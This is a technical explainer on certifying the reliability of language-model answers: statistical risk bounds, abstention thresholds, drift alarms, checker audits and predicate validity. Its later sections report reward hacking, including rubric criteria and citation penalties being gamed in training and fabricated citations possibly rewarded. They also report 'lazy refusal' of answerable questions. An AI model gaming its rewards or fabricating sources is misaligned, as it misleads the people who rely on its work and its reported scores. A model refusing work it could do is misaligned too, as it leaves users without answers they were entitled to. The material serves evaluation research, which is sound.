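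### What a guarantee costs in data

The smallest useful calibration set is one with no errors. If the true risk were 5%, the chance of n correct answers in a row would be 0.95ⁿ. For 90% confidence this chance must be at most 0.10, so

n ≥ ln(0.10) / ln(0.95) = 44.9,

or 45 answers.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound, which adds a margin to the observed risk:

upper bound = observed risk + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)),

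where δ is 0.10 for 90% confidence. With no errors, the margin alone must be at most 0.05, which takes 461 answers. The bound needs so many because it applies to any loss between 0 and 1, including partial credit, and makes no use of the fact that each answer is simply right or wrong. Kotte uses a slightly more cautious version, with ln(2/δ), which needs 600.

Each error in the sample raises the number of answers needed to certify a 5% target.

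| Errors found | Answers needed, exact binomial | Answers needed, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 461 |
| 1 | 77 | 500 |
| 2 | 105 | 538 |
| 5 | 184 | 646 |
| 10 | 306 | 812 |

For right-or-wrong labels, there is no reason to use Hoeffding's bound. For partial credit, Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend a combination of two inequalities that is tighter than Hoeffding's bound and also needs only 45 answers when the observed loss is zero.

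These figures count only released answers, so if a threshold releases 20% of answers, it takes about 225 questions to get 45. But people don't have to label every answer, because they can start with the highest scores and stop when a threshold fails. In the worked example, they would label 580 answers instead of 1,000.

The 90% confidence means that if many operators each drew a calibration set and followed the procedure, at most about one in ten would get a threshold whose true risk exceeded the target. It does not mean that each released answer has a 90% chance of being right.

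### The minimum abstention rate

Some targets are out of reach without heavy abstention, even with unlimited labels. Let μ be the base risk, which is the share of answers that are wrong when the system answers everything. Let α be the risk target and c the coverage. Errors among the released answers make up at most αc of all questions. The withheld answers make up 1 − c of all questions, and at worst every one of them is wrong. Together these must account for all the errors:

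μ ≤ αc + (1 − c).

Rearranging gives

abstention rate = 1 − c ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

With a base risk of 20% and a target of 5%, the system must abstain on at least 0.15/0.95, or 15.8%, of questions. Out of 1,000 questions, a perfect score would withhold 158 wrong answers and no correct ones. The remaining 842 answers would include 42 errors, just under 5%.

The system in the worked example has the same base risk but abstains on 52% of questions. With unlimited data, it could use a threshold of about 0.75 and abstain on roughly 34%, if the observed rates are close to the true ones. The gap between 15.8% and 34% is due to the score, because setting a threshold on it withholds many correct answers along with the wrong ones. The gap between 34% and 52% is due to having only 1,000 labelled questions. A better score or more labels can bring abstention closer to 15.8%, but only a more accurate system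 can bring it below that.

An operator can calculate this minimum before calibration. In Kotte's experiments, a 3-billion-parameter model had a base risk of 42% when finding names in news articles, so a 10% risk target required at least 35.6% abstention. A 72-billion-parameter model had a base risk of 24%, which lowered the minimum to 15.6%.

### How often real systems can meet a target

Kotte applied the fixed-order procedure to six open models on eight datasets. The tasks were finding names, extracting data fields, answering factual questions and answering multiple-choice questions. Each of the 716 configurations combined a model, a dataset, a confidence score and a risk target of 5%, 10%, 15% or 20%. The confidence level was 90%.

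| Upper bound | Configurations certified | Certified configurations that missed the target on test data, over five random splits |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 51 | 1 of 261 |
| Empirical Bernstein, which uses the variance of the losses | 72 | 1 of 361 |
| Betting test | 80 | 1 of 409 |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus, from *Learn then Test* | 94 | 6 of 479 |

The betting test starts with an imaginary stake that grows when losses are below the target and shrinks when they are above it. It certifies a threshold if the stake grows tenfold.

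The guarantees held up well, but few configurations got one. Most failures to get one were unavoidable or nearly so, because the base risk was far above the target. Averaged over five of the models, the base risk was between 33% and 80% on every dataset except the one for extracting data fields, where it was 3.3%. On the hardest dataset, meeting a 10% target required abstaining on at least 78% of questions.

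The search probably caused some failures too. It began at the strictest threshold that released at least 20 answers. None of the first three bounds in the table can meet even the 20% target with only 20 answers, so any search that began with that few stopped immediately. The counts may therefore understate how many configurations had a safe threshold.

Kotte also set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, for example moving from trivia questions to questions typed into Google. The thresholds missed the target risk of 10% on 14 of 16 transfers, and on the other two the system released almost no answers. The base risk on the new datasets was 40% to 84%, so meeting the target would have required abstaining on at least a third of questions, and on at least 82% in the worst case. Very few thresholds had a guarantee at 10% even on the original datasets, so the results do not isolate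 the effect of changing datasets.

The study also tested a rule that adjusts the threshold after every question, but the printed formula works backwards:

new threshold = old threshold + γ × (target − loss).

The system answers when its score is at or above the threshold. The loss is 1 after a wrong answer and 0 after a correct answer or an abstention. With a step size γ of 0.01, a target of 0.10 and a threshold of 0.800, a wrong answer lowers the threshold to 0.791, which makes the system less cautious, and a correct answer raises it to 0.801. Swapping the target and the loss in the update formula would correct this. The adaptive results are therefore not evidence for or against adjusting thresholds during use. The 14 failures with a fixed threshold do not depend on the update formula.

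### Errors per question and errors per answer

"At most 5% errors" can mean that the system answers at most 5% of all questions wrongly, or that at most 5% of the answers it gives are wrong. The two rates are related by

errors per question = coverage × selective risk.

A system that answers 20 of 100 questions and gets 5 of them wrong has an error rate of 5% per question but 25% per answer. It therefore meets a 5% limit on errors per question while far exceeding the same limit per answer. Someone who has received an answer needs the limit per answer, while the limit per question may suit an operator who has to correct mistakes and wants to limit their total number.

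Conformal abstention, a widely cited method, makes the first promise. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, sampled several answers to each question and asked the model how many agreed. The system gave the answer with the most agreement, or abstained if that agreement was below a threshold. They set the threshold with conformal risk control, which counts an abstention as a loss of zero and picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

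(errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of calibration questions, including those on which the system abstains. The extra 1 allows for the next question being an error.

In the worked example, this rule would choose a threshold of 0.70, because (48 + 1)/1,001 is 4.9%. But 6.5% of the answers released at that threshold are wrong. An operator who read "5% risk" as the error rate among released answers would be misled, though the rule itself isn't faulty.

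The method's basic guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold with a risk above the target. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues describe versions that hold with a chosen confidence but require a wider margin. The basic rule needs far less data than these versions. If there are no errors, 19 questions are enough for a 5% target, since 1/(19 + 1) is 5%.

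A system can keep either promise by answering very few questions. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires a certificate to cover both the selective risk and a minimum coverage. If no threshold satisfies both, the procedure refuses to certify any. For an operator who has promised to answer half of all questions, a refusal is more useful than a certificate for a system that answers 2% of them.

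### When questions or documents change

All these guarantees assume that future questions resemble the calibration questions. The assumption fails when users start asking about a new subject, when the operator replaces the documents, or when a new search component changes the scores.

If only the mix of questions changes, the operator can give more weight to the calibration questions that resemble the new ones. The change in coverage is easy to measure because it requires only the scores of the new questions, not labels. Risk is harder to measure. In 1,024 simulated cases, Liu and colleagues certified 583 when they knew exactly how the mix had changed, but only 8 when they had to estimate the change. None of these certificates was wrong. Thresholds chosen from observed rates, with no margin, produced 662 statistically significant violations. When they tried to transfer a system from questions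 about Wikipedia passages to questions about news articles, their procedure did not certify it.

Weighting also reduces the amount of usable data. The effective sample size is

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

where wᵢ is the weight of calibration question i. If 40 of 1,000 questions share all the weight equally, n_eff is 40. That is fewer than the 45 answers needed to certify a 5% risk even without errors, so it would be time to label new questions.

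Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, show why the score has to reflect the part of the system that changed. They built a test from public reading-comprehension questions, then made retrieval harder by adding irrelevant passages and weakening the search. The target error rate was 8% per question. After the change, a threshold on a score for the final answer let through errors on 31.7% of questions. A threshold on a retrieval score let through errors on 0.1%, but the system stopped or escalated 74.4% of questions before releasing an answer, compared with 45.1% with the final-answer score. The test simulated the change and did not use a full language model, so it illustrates the problem but does not show how often it occurs in practice.

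#### Detecting a change

An operator can detect a rise in risk by continuing to label some of the released answers. Checking the error rate every day and reacting whenever it exceeds 5% would cause many false alarms. Opoku and Banahene use a running alarm that allows for repeated checks, and Kotte describes a similar one that needs labels only for released answers. For a 5% target, one version starts at 1, multiplies by 2.9 after each wrong answer and multiplies by 0.9 after each correct one. If the true risk is 5%, the average multiplier is

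0.05 × 2.9 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 1,

so the total has no tendency to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 10 is at most 10%, however often the operator looks. Three errors in the first eleven answers would bring it to about 10.5 and set off the alarm.

A long run of good answers makes this alarm slow to react. After 100 correct answers in a row, the total is so small that it would take 13 consecutive errors to raise it to 10. The operator can restart the alarm every week or after each change to the documents, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

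When the alarm goes off, the safest response is to raise the threshold or send questions to a person until there are enough new labels to repeat the calibration. The new labels should cover some withheld answers. Otherwise the operator cannot tell whether a lower threshold has become safe, and the system may keep abstaining longer than necessary.

#### Adjusting the threshold during use

A system can also learn its threshold from users' reactions. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) presents a method that needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each answer. One reaction provides information about many thresholds. If an answer with a score of 0.8 is wrong, the system would have released the same error at any threshold of 0.8 or lower.

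In a simulated conversation with GPT-5.4, where the target was 10% errors per answer, the error rate was about 11% after 15,000 questions, compared with 19% without abstention. The rate was still slightly above the target, and many internal systems receive fewer than 15,000 questions in a year. The feedback came from another language model, and real users may react less often or less accurately.

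The method's guarantee allows for changes in the questions, but any excess in the error rate over the target shrinks only gradually. Lee and colleagues tested the method on 60,000 questions from an easier and a harder dataset, with a target error rate of 10%. GPT-5.4's released answers were wrong 7.0% of the time when 20% of the questions came from the harder dataset, and 13.8% of the time when 80% did.

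The guarantee also applies only to all questions together, not to each subject. Across the different mixes, the error rate was about 5% to 7% on the easier dataset and 16% to 21% on the harder one. To guarantee a 5% error rate for every subject, the operator needs to calibrate each one separately, with at least 45 released answers per subject.

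## Testing whether a predicate captures the intended property

Even if a predicate is exact and its checker is accurate, passing it may be weak evidence that an answer has the property the predicate's author wanted. For example, "Every number appears in the cited document" is exact, but its author presumably wanted the document to support each number as the answer uses it. Psychologists faced the same problem with tests of traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. They use the term construct validity for how well a test result supports a claim about the underlying property.

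### Construct validity

To assess a predicate's construct validity, its author first has to state the intended property without mentioning the checker.

| Rule | What the checker tests | Intended property |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Each number appears in the document cited for it | The document gives that number for the same company, quantity, period and unit |
| Threshold | The system abstains if its highest retrieval score is too low | The system answers when its documents support a correct answer, and abstains otherwise |

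If the author instead defined "well sourced" as "passes the sourcing rule", no evidence could ever show that the rule was wrong.

Many published tests offer little or no evidence that they measure the intended property. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the benchmarks came with evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

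Comparing tests with each other can provide evidence of whether they capture the intended property. Two tests of the same property should rank models more similarly than two tests of different properties. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to 56 benchmarks and 53 models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often agreed only weakly. The ranking of models by accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions about social bias, was closer to the rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. In some cases, benchmarks with the same score format agreed more than benchmarks for the same concept.

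An operator can compare predicates in the same way. The sourcing rule's verdicts should agree with a separate check of binding and should not depend on irrelevant features such as answer length. The per-answer pass rate fails the second test because an answer with twenty numbers has twenty chances to fail, so ranking models by this rate partly favors those that write fewer numbers.

### Auditing the checker

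Two automated checks can agree because they share a mistake, so the main evidence has to come from people. A basic audit has four steps:

1. Draw one random sample from the claims that passed and another from the claims that failed.
2. Shuffle the samples, remove the verdicts, and have experts judge each claim against the intended property.
3. Weight each sample by the number of claims it represents.
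4. Report the rates of false passes and false fails, each with an interval.

Reading only the answers that a predicate fails, as in the first inspection of NumTrace's scorer, can reveal wrongful failures but not wrongful passes. *Natural-Language Zero-Knowledge Verification via Skeptical MCP Tools* (2026) contains both kinds of error. One grader used keywords to detect agents that falsely reported success. It flagged 47 replies from one model in one setup, but none contained a false report. In 32 of them, the agent had correctly reported an error but used the word "submitted". Another grader checked for a required phrase and passed a reply that stated the opposite: "you cannot download the proof until the job is done".

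In this invented example, a checker has judged 10,000 claims, and experts label 300 passes and 300 fails.

| | Claims | Labelled | Wrong verdicts | Error rate (95% interval) | Estimated errors in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 9,000 | 300 | 12 | 4% (2.1% to 6.9%) | 360 false passes |
| Failed | 1,000 | 300 | 60 | 20% (16% to 25%) | 200 false fails |

About 360 bad claims passed and 800 failed, so the checker missed 31% of the bad claims. An operator who pooled the two samples without weighting them would count 12 misses among 252 bad claims and conclude that the checker missed only 5%. At the two ends of the interval for the false-pass rate, 2.1% and 6.9%, the checker would have missed about 19% and 44% of the bad claims. Labelling more passes would narrow this range.

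Weighting can also lower an estimate. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) audited the tasks in a computer security benchmark. Reviewers who could not see the earlier labels checked 90 of 1,400 tasks, sampling more heavily from the groups already labelled as inconsistent. They found two wrong labels, or 2.2% of the sample. Both were among the 25 tasks checked from a group of 149, so the weighted estimate of the share of wrong labels was (149/1,400) × (2/25), or 0.85%.

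Other information may reveal a hidden verdict, so *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), which tested a program that classifies changes to security software, also withheld the developers' notes explaining each change. Experts also make mistakes, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that comparing a checker with imperfect labels measures its agreement with the labellers rather than its accuracy. Having two experts separately label some of the same claims shows how much careful people can disagree.

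An audit can also correct later pass rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this for language model judges, with an interval that covers the uncertainty in both the audit and the new results. Suppose a checker passes a share *a* of good claims and a share *b* of bad ones. The standard correction is

share of good claims = (pass rate − b) / (a − b).

In the example, *a* is 97.7% and *b* is 31.0%. If 85% of claims passed the following month, the estimated share of good claims would be (0.85 − 0.31)/(0.977 − 0.31), or 81%. The correction assumes that *a* and *b* have stayed the same, which is doubtful if the operator has changed the model or the search component.

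### How base rates change the meaning of a flag

Suppose a check catches 90% of bad claims and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 claims when 2% or 30% of them are bad.

| | 2% bad | 30% bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad claims flagged | 18 of 20 | 270 of 300 |
| Good claims flagged | 49 of 980 | 35 of 700 |
| Share of flags that are right | 18/67 = 27% | 270/305 = 89% |
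| Share of passing claims that are bad | 2/933 = 0.2% | 30/695 = 4.3% |

In general, if a share π of claims is bad, the check flags a share *s* of the bad claims and a share *f* of the good ones, then

share of flags that are right = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π)).

Improving the model therefore makes each flag less likely to be correct, even though the check stays the same. A reviewer who sees mostly false alarms may start to ignore them. The operator has to measure *s* and *f* separately to find out whether the check itself has become worse.

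Test sets full of deliberate errors overstate how often a judge's flags are right. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language model judges on 624 citations, 81.6% of which did not support their claims. GPT-5.4-mini wrongly rejected 18.3% of the citations that did support their claims, the lowest rate of the eight. At most 96% of its rejections on this test could be right, and that assumes it caught every bad citation. With the same error rates and only 2% of citations bad, the figure would be about 10%. The benchmark was a single report designed to be difficult, so judges might reject fewer good citations in ordinary use.

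### Small edits with a known verdict

An audit finds only the errors that a system happens to make. A tester can also start from a correct answer and change one thing, and so know the right verdict in advance. Suppose a user asks for Example Corp's revenue in 2025, the highest retrieval score is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5. The correct answer is "Example Corp's revenue was $448.3 million in 2025", with a citation to the annual report. Each of the five edits below should change the verdict from pass to fail.

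| Edit | Edited case | Sourcing rule | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the company | "Sample Ltd's revenue was $448.3 million in 2025" | Pass (defeated) | Pass (defeated) |
| Change the year | "Example Corp's revenue was $448.3 million in 2024" | Pass (defeated) | Pass (defeated) |
| Delete the evidence | The answer stays, but the report no longer contains $448.3 million | Fail (correct) | Depends on the new retrieval score |
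| Use a vague phrase | "Example Corp's revenue was strong in 2025" | Pass (defeated) | Pass (defeated) |
| Refuse | The system abstains, although the report has the figure | Pass (defeated) | Pass (defeated) |

The changed year passes the sourcing rule because "2024" also appears in the report. Deleting the evidence works only if the same digits appear nowhere else in the document. The companion rule, which requires the system to state the figure or explicitly abstain, would catch the vague phrase but not the refusal. To catch needless refusals, the tester must include questions answerable from the documents and count how often the system declines them.

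The threshold rule depends only on the retrieval score and on whether the system abstained, so rewording an answer cannot change whether it passes. A better test is to change the documents or the question and repeat the search. If the tester deletes every passage that gives the 2025 revenue, the system should abstain. But a passage about 2024 may still score 0.88, and the rule would then allow an answer.

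#### Harmless edits

A checker that rejected everything would catch every damaging edit, so the test also needs edits that should not change the verdict. Leung and colleagues tested judges with 19 kinds of damaging edit, including wrong dates, wrong companies and exaggerated figures. The judges caught about 86% of the subtlest kinds and nearly all of the most obvious. But they also rejected between 18.3% and 47.0% of the citations that supported their claims, which the damaging edits alone would not have revealed.

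Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Number Citation Swaps*, used both harmful and harmless edits. They took calculations based on company reports and moved a citation to another table cell that held the same number. In one case, a stock index stood at 191 in both 2010 and 2011, so moving the citation from 2010 to 2011 left the digits and arithmetic unchanged but made the source wrong. A digit check passes every such swap. Other swaps were harmless because the two cells stated the same fact, as when one period's closing balance is the next period's opening balance.

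Jev is a model that estimates the probability that a citation supports a calculation. In a test on 36 new pages, a reviewer found 15 pairs in which the original citation was valid and the swapped one was not. With a cutoff of 0.8, Jev accepted two of those 15 wrong citations and rejected 25 of the 53 valid citations in the full set. With explicit column labels added, it rejected those two wrong citations as well, but it still rejected 24 valid ones. One reviewer judged a small, constructed set, so the results don't show how common either error is in practice.

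The intended verdicts also need checking. *EviDial* (2026), which tests systems that look for signs of depression in interviews, assigned an expected verdict to each kind of edit. People who judged the edited interviews without knowing the expected verdict agreed with it in 80% to 92% of cases. When people find an edit unclear, a checker that disagrees with the expected verdict may not be wrong. Vague replacements are especially hard to write well. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) replaced a list of specific links between United Nations development goals with a phrase calling one goal "central to progress across all SDGs". The new sentence sounds informed and may be true, but it omits the specific links that supported it.

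#### Testing a whole set of rules

Edits can also show whether several rules work together. In *HERALD*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) audited a reward for search agents before using it in training. The reward combined points for correct, well-supported answers with penalties for various kinds of cheating. They edited records and counted an edit as successful if the new version scored at least as high as the original.

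Deleting the agent's searches and citing a nonexistent document both failed on all 593 questions. Replacing a citation with a real document that the agent had never retrieved succeeded on 4.3% of questions, or 6.7% when the testers picked the most successful of up to eight replacements. Raising the penalty for such citations reduced the success rate to zero. With no successes in 593 questions, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is still 0.5%.

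Adding further penalties made the reward easier to cheat again. In one case, an edit that replaced a citation gained 0.81 points under the original reward, and the larger penalty of 1.2 turned this into a loss of 0.39. But another penalty had deducted 0.8 points for the original citation because the dataset did not list the cited passage as supporting evidence. Replacing the citation removed that deduction, so the edit gained 0.41 points overall. With all the penalties in place, such edits succeeded on 3.4% of questions. A tester should therefore repeat the whole set of edits after adding any rule, even one that seems certain to make the check stricter.

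### A shortcut that failed as search improved

To grade abstention, an evaluator has to know whether the retrieved passages contain the answer. Reading them all takes a lot of work, but many benchmarks list the documents known to be relevant to each question. As a shortcut, the evaluator can treat a question as unanswerable, and count an abstention as correct, if none of the retrieved passages comes from a listed document.

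In *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, Kochergin and Konovalov (2026) tested the shortcut on 858 questions from conversations, using four search systems. The language model phi-4 judged whether the first five passages for each question supported a reference answer. Search quality in the table is a score from 0 to 1 for how well a system ranks the listed documents. Precision is the share of questions labelled unanswerable whose passages lacked the answer, excluding partial cases.

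| Search system | Search quality | Questions labelled unanswerable | Of these, passages contained the answer | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords, latest question only | 0.18 | 72% | 28% | 0.68 |
| Keywords, whole conversation | 0.44 | 35% | 45% | 0.44 |
| Keywords, with expanded queries | 0.55 | 23% | 68% | 0.18 |
| Expanded queries and embeddings | 0.59 | 18% | 72% | 0.10 |

The better systems found answers in documents that were not on the list. One user asked why glucose meters don't detect other sugars. The search returned a passage explaining that the meter's enzyme is specific to glucose. The listed document contained an identical passage, but the retrieved copy had a different identifier, so the shortcut labelled the question unanswerable. Scoring against that label would penalize a model for answering correctly and reward it for abstaining.

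Base rates explain part of the fall in precision. The number of questions whose passages lacked the answer fell from 386 with the weakest search to 42 with the strongest, so even an equally good check would have had lower precision. But the shortcut also became a worse check. By these figures, it caught 375 of the 386 but only about 13 of the 42. Youden's J, the share of bad cases a check catches minus the share of good cases it wrongly flags, fell from 0.52 to 0.15.

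Because phi-4 might accept any passage on the right topic, Kochergin and Konovalov had Claude Opus 5.5 label 250 sets of passages without showing it which search system had produced them. Precision again fell, from 0.70 to 0.21. phi-4 also accepted 4.1% of passages taken from unrelated conversations. Given the retrieved passages, a small model, Qwen3-4B, correctly answered 62% to 67% of the questions that the shortcut had wrongly labelled unanswerable, but only 1% without them. The labelling models often disagreed on individual cases, so the direction of the change in precision is more certain than its size.

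The problem also appeared on MTRAG, a benchmark for which human annotators had chosen the relevant passages. Precision there fell from 0.72 to 0.50.

The shortcut changed what an evaluator would conclude. Replacing its labels with phi-4's changed the direction or statistical significance of 75 of the 258 comparisons between models and search systems, while replacing phi-4 with another judge changed only 25. The shortcut also favoured the wrong signal for abstention. With the second search system, its labels made the retrieval score appear to predict unanswerable questions better than any model's confidence, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.63. With phi-4's labels, Qwen3-4B's confidence was the best signal, at 0.74. The shortcut favours the retrieval score because it records whether the search found a listed document, which a retrieval score predicts well. An operator who tuned the threshold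 rule with these labels would be evaluating the search component against its own results.

In a single audit of the weakest search system, the label would have seemed mediocre but usable. The operator needs to repeat the audit after each improvement to the search, because the errors can change even when the predicate does not.

### Training and selecting models to pass

Optimising for a predicate also changes its errors. A developer who trains a model to pass, or keeps the prompt with the highest pass rate, favours false passes along with good answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that works without reference answers and caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. An audit of only the weak model's answers would not have revealed this drop. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that training could slow down, stall or fail completely depending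 on the pattern of errors, which neither the overall error rate nor Youden's J captures.

#### Familiar constraints

A model that follows familiar constraints well may still fail on new ones. Leading models of 2025, such as GPT-4.1, did well on IFEval's constraints but scored below 50% on the new ones in IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues found that even the numbers in a constraint mattered. A model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than a model trained on limits of 1 to 20. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked at least as well as training on the test range itself.

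Training on more constraints also made models neglect the request. In one example, the task was to find the price that would maximise a flower shop's profit, using the words "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder" and meeting other constraints. The trained model kept repeating the required words and never solved the problem.

Pyatkin and colleagues tried adding a second reward. A response that passed the constraints gained a point if a general preference model rated it highly, and lost half a point otherwise.

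| | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 (general helpfulness) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Trained on constraints only | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Trained with both rewards | 30 | 31.6 |

The second reward restored most of the lost helpfulness but eliminated most of the gain on unfamiliar constraints. Later benchmarks were designed to have more meaningful constraints. *LIFT* (2026) adds requirements about content, as well as constraints that apply to only part of an answer.

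A better checker reduces the problem but doesn't fix a poor choice of predicates. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on lists of criteria for medical and scientific answers. Three stronger judges reviewed the criteria that each model was newly credited with satisfying. When the weak judge GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, the share of these new credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With a stronger judge supplying the reward, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Even then, judges who compared whole answers without the criteria preferred the original model. Training had improved completeness and made required content more common, but factual correctness and conciseness had declined. The sourcing rule carries a similar risk, because it tests whether something is present, not whether the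 answer is good.

#### Rewards for citations

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, studied open models at several stages of training. Fabrication rose from 4.8% in base models, which have only learned to predict text, to 56.7% in models with further training. Asking for citations increased fabrication in the further-trained models, and the effect was 47.8 percentage points larger than in the base models. A simple scorer based only on surface features of the citations rated the further-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because those answers contained more citations.

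We would expect this if training had rewarded answers for looking well sourced. Naboulsi's conclusion is "possibly, but not proven", because these models are also better at following instructions, including an instruction to provide citations. Settling the question would require training models with different rewards.

Liu and colleagues ran a small experiment of that kind with the reward they had audited. Two training runs differed only in the penalty for citing documents that the agent had not retrieved. The larger penalty improved citation precision by an average of 2.0 percentage points, but they found no evidence that it reduced citations of unretrieved documents. These citations were already so rare that the penalty applied to only 18 of 58,368 training responses. In two of the seven groups containing a penalized response, every response had the same fault, so subtracting the group's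 average cancelled the penalty. An audit of a reward can therefore find a real weakness that training has little chance to correct.

Another approach makes the rewarded property harder to imitate. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) gives credit for a fact only if a citation supports it and a chain of other supported facts connects it to the final answer, so adding irrelevant citations earns no credit.

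#### Rewards for abstention

Ordinary training does not reward a model for abstaining, and stating a penalty in the prompt may not change its behaviour. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) found that the frontier models of the time typically abstained on less than 1% of questions even when the prompt stated severe penalties, and their error rates stayed above 10%.

But rewarding abstention can make a model refuse questions it could answer. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes "lazy refusal" in search agents, where declining takes much less work than a multi-step search. Its remedy gives a smaller reward for abstaining on questions the model can probably answer, and reduces that reward further if the model starts to refuse too often. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for abstaining could considerably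 reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

A reward that only checks for a refusal will accept "I cannot answer that", whatever the reason. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) adds a check that the refusal correctly identifies what is missing. Under such a rule, "The report covers 2024 and 2025, but not 2026" would pass and a generic apology would not. The paper's 3-billion-parameter model became competitive with much larger ones on unanswerable questions and kept its strong performance on answerable ones.

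### Fixed predicates and changing criteria

Anyone can read a fixed predicate, such as the sourcing rule, and see why an answer failed. It takes little compute to run and always returns the same verdict for the same answer, so an operator can compare pass rates from different months. Its errors also tend to be predictable. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based mathematics checkers are almost always right when they accept an answer, but on average reject 7% to 14% of correct answers. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers. One language model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong mathematics answers.

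*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found judges more accurate than rules on a fixed set of answers because judges handle unexpected wording better. But in training, models learned to exploit judges more easily than rules. The paper recommends using rules where they rarely make either kind of error, and combining rules with a judge elsewhere. A judge's behavior can also change without anyone editing the judge. Naboulsi's judge looked up each citation on the web, and partway through the study its searches became less reliable, so it started to classify real works as fabricated. Naboulsi detected the problem while still collecting data, and measured the resulting errors by having some citations judged again.

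The strongest argument against fixing a predicate in advance is that people may not know what they want until they see some answers. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) found that people revised their criteria as they graded a model's outputs, and called this "criteria drift". For example, an analyst might require a source for every figure, then read twenty answers and realise that the real problem is figures from the wrong year.

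Revised criteria are not always better. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), experts who had written criteria in advance added more about formatting and readability after reading the outputs. The researchers asked whether the experts had discovered what mattered or were just reacting to the examples. An operator can test this by applying the new criteria to answers that were not used to write them. Standards can also shift between rounds of grading. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) warns that a system tuned to one round of human ratings may appear to improve, but that the gain may vanish after accounting for the change in standards.

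Operators can revise predicates and still keep most of the benefits of fixed ones by versioning them. *Logical AI OS* (2026) describes one such process for an instruction-following checker. Two auditors reviewed the checker's verdicts separately, and the author settled their disagreements by general principles, such as whether punctuation counts towards length, instead of case by case. After correcting the checker, the auditors examined 86 verdicts that had changed, which led to one more fix. The author then froze the checker and left any later problems for the next version. Operators should also rescore a sample of old answers with each new version. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a rise in the pass rate comes from better answers or an easier rule.
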